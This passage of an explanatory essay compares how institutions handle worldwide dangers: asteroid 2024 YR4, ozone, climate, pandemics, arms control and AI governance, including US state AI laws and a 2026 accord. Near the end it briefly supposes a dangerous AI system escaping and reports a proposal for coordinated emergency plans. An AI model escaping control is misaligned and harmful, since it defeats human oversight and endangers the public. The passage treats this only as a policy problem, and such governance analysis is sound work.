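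Trust may matter more than the type of government. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), a study of 177 countries in *The Lancet*, found lower infection rates where people trusted their government and one another more. If the link was causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least Denmark's level might have prevented about 40 percent of infections. Bostrom thinks universal surveillance could increase trust by reducing crime. It could also destroy trust if people came to see their government as a jailer. No country has tried a system complete enough to show which would happen.

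## What existing institutions have achieved

Governments have dealt with some worldwide dangers without a world government or universal surveillance, and have failed with others. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett treats protection against such dangers as a global public good, and explains much of the difference by which countries' efforts it depends on. One capable country can protect everyone by deflecting an asteroid. Protecting the ozone layer and the climate depends on the sum of what many countries do. Eradicating a disease depends on the country that does least, because the disease can spread again from there. Controlling weapons depends on what Barrett calls "mutual restraint", in which states agree on what they ought not to do.

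A single country that looks for asteroids can protect all the others, but polio has to be eradicated in every country because any one where it remains can reinfect the rest.

### One asteroid and one capable actor

On 27 December 2024, a NASA-funded telescope in Chile found the asteroid 2024 YR4, which had passed closest to the Earth two days earlier. It is about 60 metres across, large enough to devastate a city but not to threaten humanity. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) compares it with the roughly 20-metre meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013, damaging more than 7,200 buildings and injuring over 1,500 people.

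By late January 2025, the estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 had passed 1 percent, the level at which NASA must notify other US agencies. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which NASA coordinates, also had to alert the UN's space office and the group that plans asteroid missions. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the chance at 1.3 percent and listed the regions at risk. It was the network's first such warning, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026).

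The estimated probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth reached 3.1 percent on 18 February 2025, the highest NASA had recorded for an object of that size or larger. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that the estimate fell to 1.5 percent the next day and 0.28 percent the day after. On 24 February, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put it at 0.004 percent.

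The rise in the estimated risk before it fell did not mean that the astronomers had made a mistake. At first, astronomers know only that an asteroid will be somewhere along a line in space on the day in question. If the line is 1.3 million kilometres long and the Earth, about 12,700 kilometres wide, lies on it, the chance of an impact is roughly 1 percent. If new observations shorten the line to 425,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3 percent. Usually the line then shrinks until the Earth is no longer on it, and the chance drops to almost nothing.

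The asteroid 2024 YR4 still had a 4.3 percent chance of hitting the Moon until February 2026, when the James Webb Space Telescope observed it again. NASA (2026) now expects it to pass 21,200 kilometres from the lunar surface. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) reports that the new data rule out an impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

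At least 63 observatories and other instruments contributed, including an independent astronomer's 26-centimetre telescope in Japan. Borzych thinks astronomers in earlier decades would have missed the asteroid or lost track of it. The warning prompted agencies to follow their notification rules and astronomers to refine the orbit with some of the world's largest telescopes, and nobody had to persuade a reluctant government first.

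Deflection is less certain. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small, harmless asteroid and measurably changed its orbit, but nobody has yet had to deflect a dangerous one. NASA has also found fewer than half of the near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across, although Congress told it in 2005 to find 90 percent of them by 2020. In a review of Barrett's book, Anomaly (2009) notes that even goods one country could supply alone tend to be undersupplied, because each government able to pay for them would rather another did.

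### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later agreed to phase them out. Every UN member has joined the protocol. Scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066.

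The problem was unusually well suited to cooperation. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* cites an easily understood harm (skin cancer), scientific agreement, and reasonable substitutes for the gases. Most countries expected to gain more than they paid, and some influential ones would have gained even by acting alone.

The treaty also made it costly to stay out, because members restricted trade with non-members once enough countries had signed. In a simple example with 100 identical countries, a country that gives up the gases pays 3 and brings a benefit of 0.1 to every country, itself included. If all of them do so, each pays 3 and gains 10. But without the trade restrictions, a country that stays out saves 3 and loses only 0.1, so each would rather leave the work to others.

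Now suppose that trade with any one country is worth 0.1, and that members and non-members stop trading with each other. The first countries to join would lose nearly all their trade, so the trade ban should wait until enough have signed. Once 65 countries have joined, each remaining country does better by joining too. If giving up the gases cost 9 instead of 3, the threshold would rise to 95, although every country would still be better off with full membership.

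The response to a violation showed that the Montreal Protocol still affects behaviour. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years, and others soon traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted illegal producers, and emissions fell sharply.

### Why climate policy has been harder

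Carbon dioxide is much harder to give up than CFCs because it comes from the energy that every economy uses. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty must at once persuade countries to join, make them comply, and require deep cuts. Achieving one or two of these is easy. The UN's 1992 climate convention had nearly universal membership and perfect compliance, but it didn't require anyone to cut emissions.

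The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emissions limits, but only for richer countries. The United States never joined. Canada did, but its emissions in 2005 were 30 percent above its target, and the treaty gave it little reason to comply. In 1988 a conference in Toronto had called for global carbon dioxide emissions to fall by 20 percent by 2005, but by 2004 they had risen by 32 percent.

Barrett compares Kyoto with the World Trade Organization. In 2002 the United States put illegal tariffs on imported steel, and the European Union prepared to retaliate against products such as citrus fruit from Florida, a state that mattered in the next presidential election. President Bush removed the tariffs before the retaliation began. The threat worked because Europe had an incentive to carry it out.

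The same method is harder to apply to carbon. Making two identical steel beams can cause very different emissions, depending on how each factory gets its electricity, so officials struggle to set a fair charge at the border. The European Union began a version of this charge in January 2026 for goods including steel and cement. Such a charge can stop factories from gaining an advantage by moving abroad, but Barrett points out that it does not by itself stop a country from leaving the cuts to others. He preferred separate agreements for particular gases and industries. Governments did something similar in 2016, when they used the Montreal Protocol to limit hydrofluorocarbons, powerful warming gases that had replaced CFCs.

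The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country set its own target and has no penalty for missing it. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports Barrett's argument that the agreement lacks the incentives to make countries do their part. The United States left the agreement for a second time in January 2026. Projected warming has nevertheless fallen. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8 °C of warming this century, compared with 3 to 3.5 °C when governments adopted the agreement. Solar panels became far cheaper over the same decade, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement the agreement caused.

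Another obstacle is that nobody knows exactly where the worst damage begins. Researchers have studied this with games in which a group must contribute enough money to avoid a simulated catastrophe. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* suggests that uncertainty about the threshold may have to shrink to between 10 and 30 percent of its value before groups act together to avoid crossing it. Even an early warning did not make groups cautious. In one version of the game, contributing a total of $132 guaranteed safety, but groups did not take that precaution.

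### Outbreaks and the weakest member

In 1977 a hospital cook in Somalia became the last person to catch smallpox naturally. Until then, countries that had eliminated the disease could still import it. If 190 countries each had an independent 99 percent chance of eliminating a disease, there would be only about a 15 percent chance that all of them would succeed. Rich countries therefore protect themselves when they pay for vaccines and laboratories elsewhere.

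Such spending has stopped at least one dangerous outbreak from growing. When a traveller brought Ebola to Lagos in 2014, Nigerian officials used staff and an emergency centre from the polio campaign to trace his contacts. Nigeria had only twenty cases and eight deaths, although the virus had arrived in a city of well over ten million people.

When a new disease emerges, the country where it first appears matters most. The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, require a government to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency. But reporting can harm the country that does it. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, dozens of countries quickly restricted travel from southern Africa. A government that expects such restrictions has a reason to wait for more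 evidence before reporting.

WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, partly to offer a better bargain. Countries would share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make a fifth of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO, at least half of that as a donation. However, governments left the details to an annex, and the agreement cannot open for signature until they adopt that annex. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

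The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left the WHO in January 2026. The agreement would not let the WHO order lockdowns or vaccinations, and it sets no penalty for a government that hides an outbreak. Although it could make cooperation more attractive, it could not compel the weakest member to act.

### Treaties to restrain weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970. Five nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament, and the other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that those members do not divert uranium or plutonium to weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and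 North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only partly responsible for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, because governments that don't want them are the most willing to sign. South Korea had a secret weapons programme when it ratified the treaty in 1975, and it backed down largely because the United States threatened to withdraw support. South Africa dismantled six bombs before joining in 1991, for reasons that included the end of the Cold War. In both cases the decision had other causes, and the treaty contributed by letting outsiders verify it. Verification is still valuable because neighbours who can't check may start their own programmes.

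The nuclear powers have kept their side of the bargain less well. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two sides carried out 328 inspections before stopping in 2020 because of Covid-19, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

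President Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but a promise without inspections is a weak substitute. In the earlier game, where states race only out of fear, a government races once it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that its rival is racing. Inspectors helped keep such suspicions low.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial secrets.

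The first of these objections has some merit, because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same equipment. Suppose 5 of the world's 10,000 relevant laboratories are making weapons, and inspections flag half of these and 1 percent of the rest. Inspectors would then get about 100 false alarms for every two or three real ones. But an alarm could lead to a closer inspection, and a government planning a secret programme would face a 50 percent chance of exposure at each site. Even an imperfect inspection system, which the convention lacks, could therefore deter some cheating.

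### Which of these problems AI resembles

AI has features of all four problems. If one laboratory discovered how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intended, it could publish the method for everyone. The gradual replacement of workers depends on the combined choices of thousands of companies. A race between rival companies or states calls for mutual restraint. And if a single runaway system could cause a catastrophe, everyone's safety would depend on the least careful developer.

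That last problem is much easier to solve while few developers can build the most dangerous systems, because each new developer adds another chance of a disastrous mistake. Governments therefore have more to gain from agreeing on safety rules before the technology spreads.

Most proposals for international control of AI borrow from nuclear arms control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that make this comparison. Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", and most of those stress its limits. Inspectors can measure uranium, but software is easy to copy and changes quickly. Private companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled the early nuclear programmes. Governments also disagree about the danger of AI in a way they did not about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

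One way to verify an AI agreement is to inspect the advanced chips that AI needs instead of the software. Hatz cites a study in which Mauricio Baker argues that checking an AI agreement could become about as manageable as checking past nuclear ones, if governments developed the methods in advance. But unlike uranium, chips give off no radiation for a detector to find. Once someone leaks a trained model, others can also run it without repeating the chip-intensive training.

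Hatz argues that comparing nuclear technology with AI is useful even where the two differ, partly because past failures contain warnings. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve America's lead. A plan that froze today's ranking of AI powers would probably look just as unfair to those behind. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and each saw an advantage in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. This precedent is discouraging because it suggests rivals may not agree until the danger is already extreme. But it is a single case, and Hatz reports that some of the historians she reviewed warn against relying on it too heavily.

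In *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review of Matthijs Maas's book *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, Chesterman (2026) doubts that copying any existing institution would be enough. He notes that the book uses the word "we" more than 400 times, as if one group were in charge, when in practice a few companies decide what to build, how fast, and when to release it. Chesterman also thinks major change in international institutions requires a crisis. The League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. He cites the Montreal Protocol as proof that swift action is sometimes possible, but AI lacks the scientific consensus that helped the protocol.

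States still have considerable power over these companies. American export controls have limited who can buy the most advanced chips, but such controls depend on who is in office. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended them to some trained models. The next administration declined to enforce that rule, though it kept controls on chips.

### AI rules at the end of 2026

Global AI governance is almost entirely voluntary. A UN scientific panel on AI published its preliminary report in July 2026, and governments held the first UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva the same month, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Neither the panel nor the dialogue can bind companies or countries, and neither covers military AI, including its use in nuclear command. Also in July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create a World AI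 Cooperation Organization.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will choose and presumably pay the auditors, who may hesitate to criticise a client. A company that broke its promise would face no legal penalty under the accord, though it would risk its reputation and the government's goodwill.

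Three US states have gone further and passed laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of frontier AI to publish safety frameworks, follow them, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. State officials will oversee the law.

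Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and also applies to large frontier developers. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028. California and New York rely mainly on what companies disclose, which makes it harder to discover risks that a company has missed or hidden.

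The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models, which would be $1.5 billion for the same company. A small fine would not by itself outweigh the profit from releasing a leading model a month early, though it can matter if it leads to lawsuits or makes customers leave.

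These rules have made companies disclose more. There is little public evidence so far that any rule has made a company hold back a dangerous model. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were the companies' own decisions, and the accord's first deadline has not yet passed.

The rules also focus on preventing accidents and cover much less about what to do after one. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) finds the same gap in companies' own policies, which specify when a company should add safeguards or stop a release, but not how it would work with rivals, power companies and governments if a dangerous system escaped. Mengesha proposes a public registry where all these parties would file plans for a set of imagined emergencies. Officials could then find gaps, such as two companies each expecting the other to shut down a shared data centre.

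A registry would still depend on companies filing honest plans, and companies have reasons to stay vague. Many governments are also not ready to help. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing information about near misses.

### Plans that cover every hazard

When a separate agency handles each danger, the agencies can miss how disasters combine. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 is meant to correct this. It mandated the risk assessment that RAND published in 2024 and requires a new one at least every ten years. The government must also add a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe to its emergency plans, and test that strategy in an exercise. The Act binds federal agencies but not companies or other countries. It can lead officials to consider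 neglected dangers, but it does not oblige Congress to fund what they recommend.

Many countries also keep a national risk register, a list that scores each danger by its likelihood and impact. Britain has published one since 2008. Its scoring shows why such lists suit ordinary emergencies better than existential risks. In the 2023 edition, the highest band for deaths began at just over 1,000, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people and one that killed the whole population could receive the same score. The register also covered no more than the next five years, which understates dangers that grow over decades.

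In 2021, the UN Secretary-General proposed an "emergency platform" that would bring together governments, companies and international agencies during a global shock of any kind. Some governments feared it would give him too much authority. In the 2024 Pact for the Future, UN members instead asked him to consider ways to improve the UN's response to such shocks within its existing powers.

Covid-19 tested whether listing a risk changes what a government does. Britain's register had ranked pandemic influenza among the most serious risks for years. In 2016 officials rehearsed a severe flu outbreak in an exercise called Cygnus, which produced 22 recommendations. By June 2020, months into the pandemic, the government had completed eight of them. A public inquiry concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic and had given too little thought to stopping a virus from spreading.

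After MERS, a coronavirus disease like Covid-19, killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, the government changed the law so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency. By early March 2020 South Korea was testing more than 10,000 people a day for Covid-19, while Britain was still struggling to expand its testing capacity.
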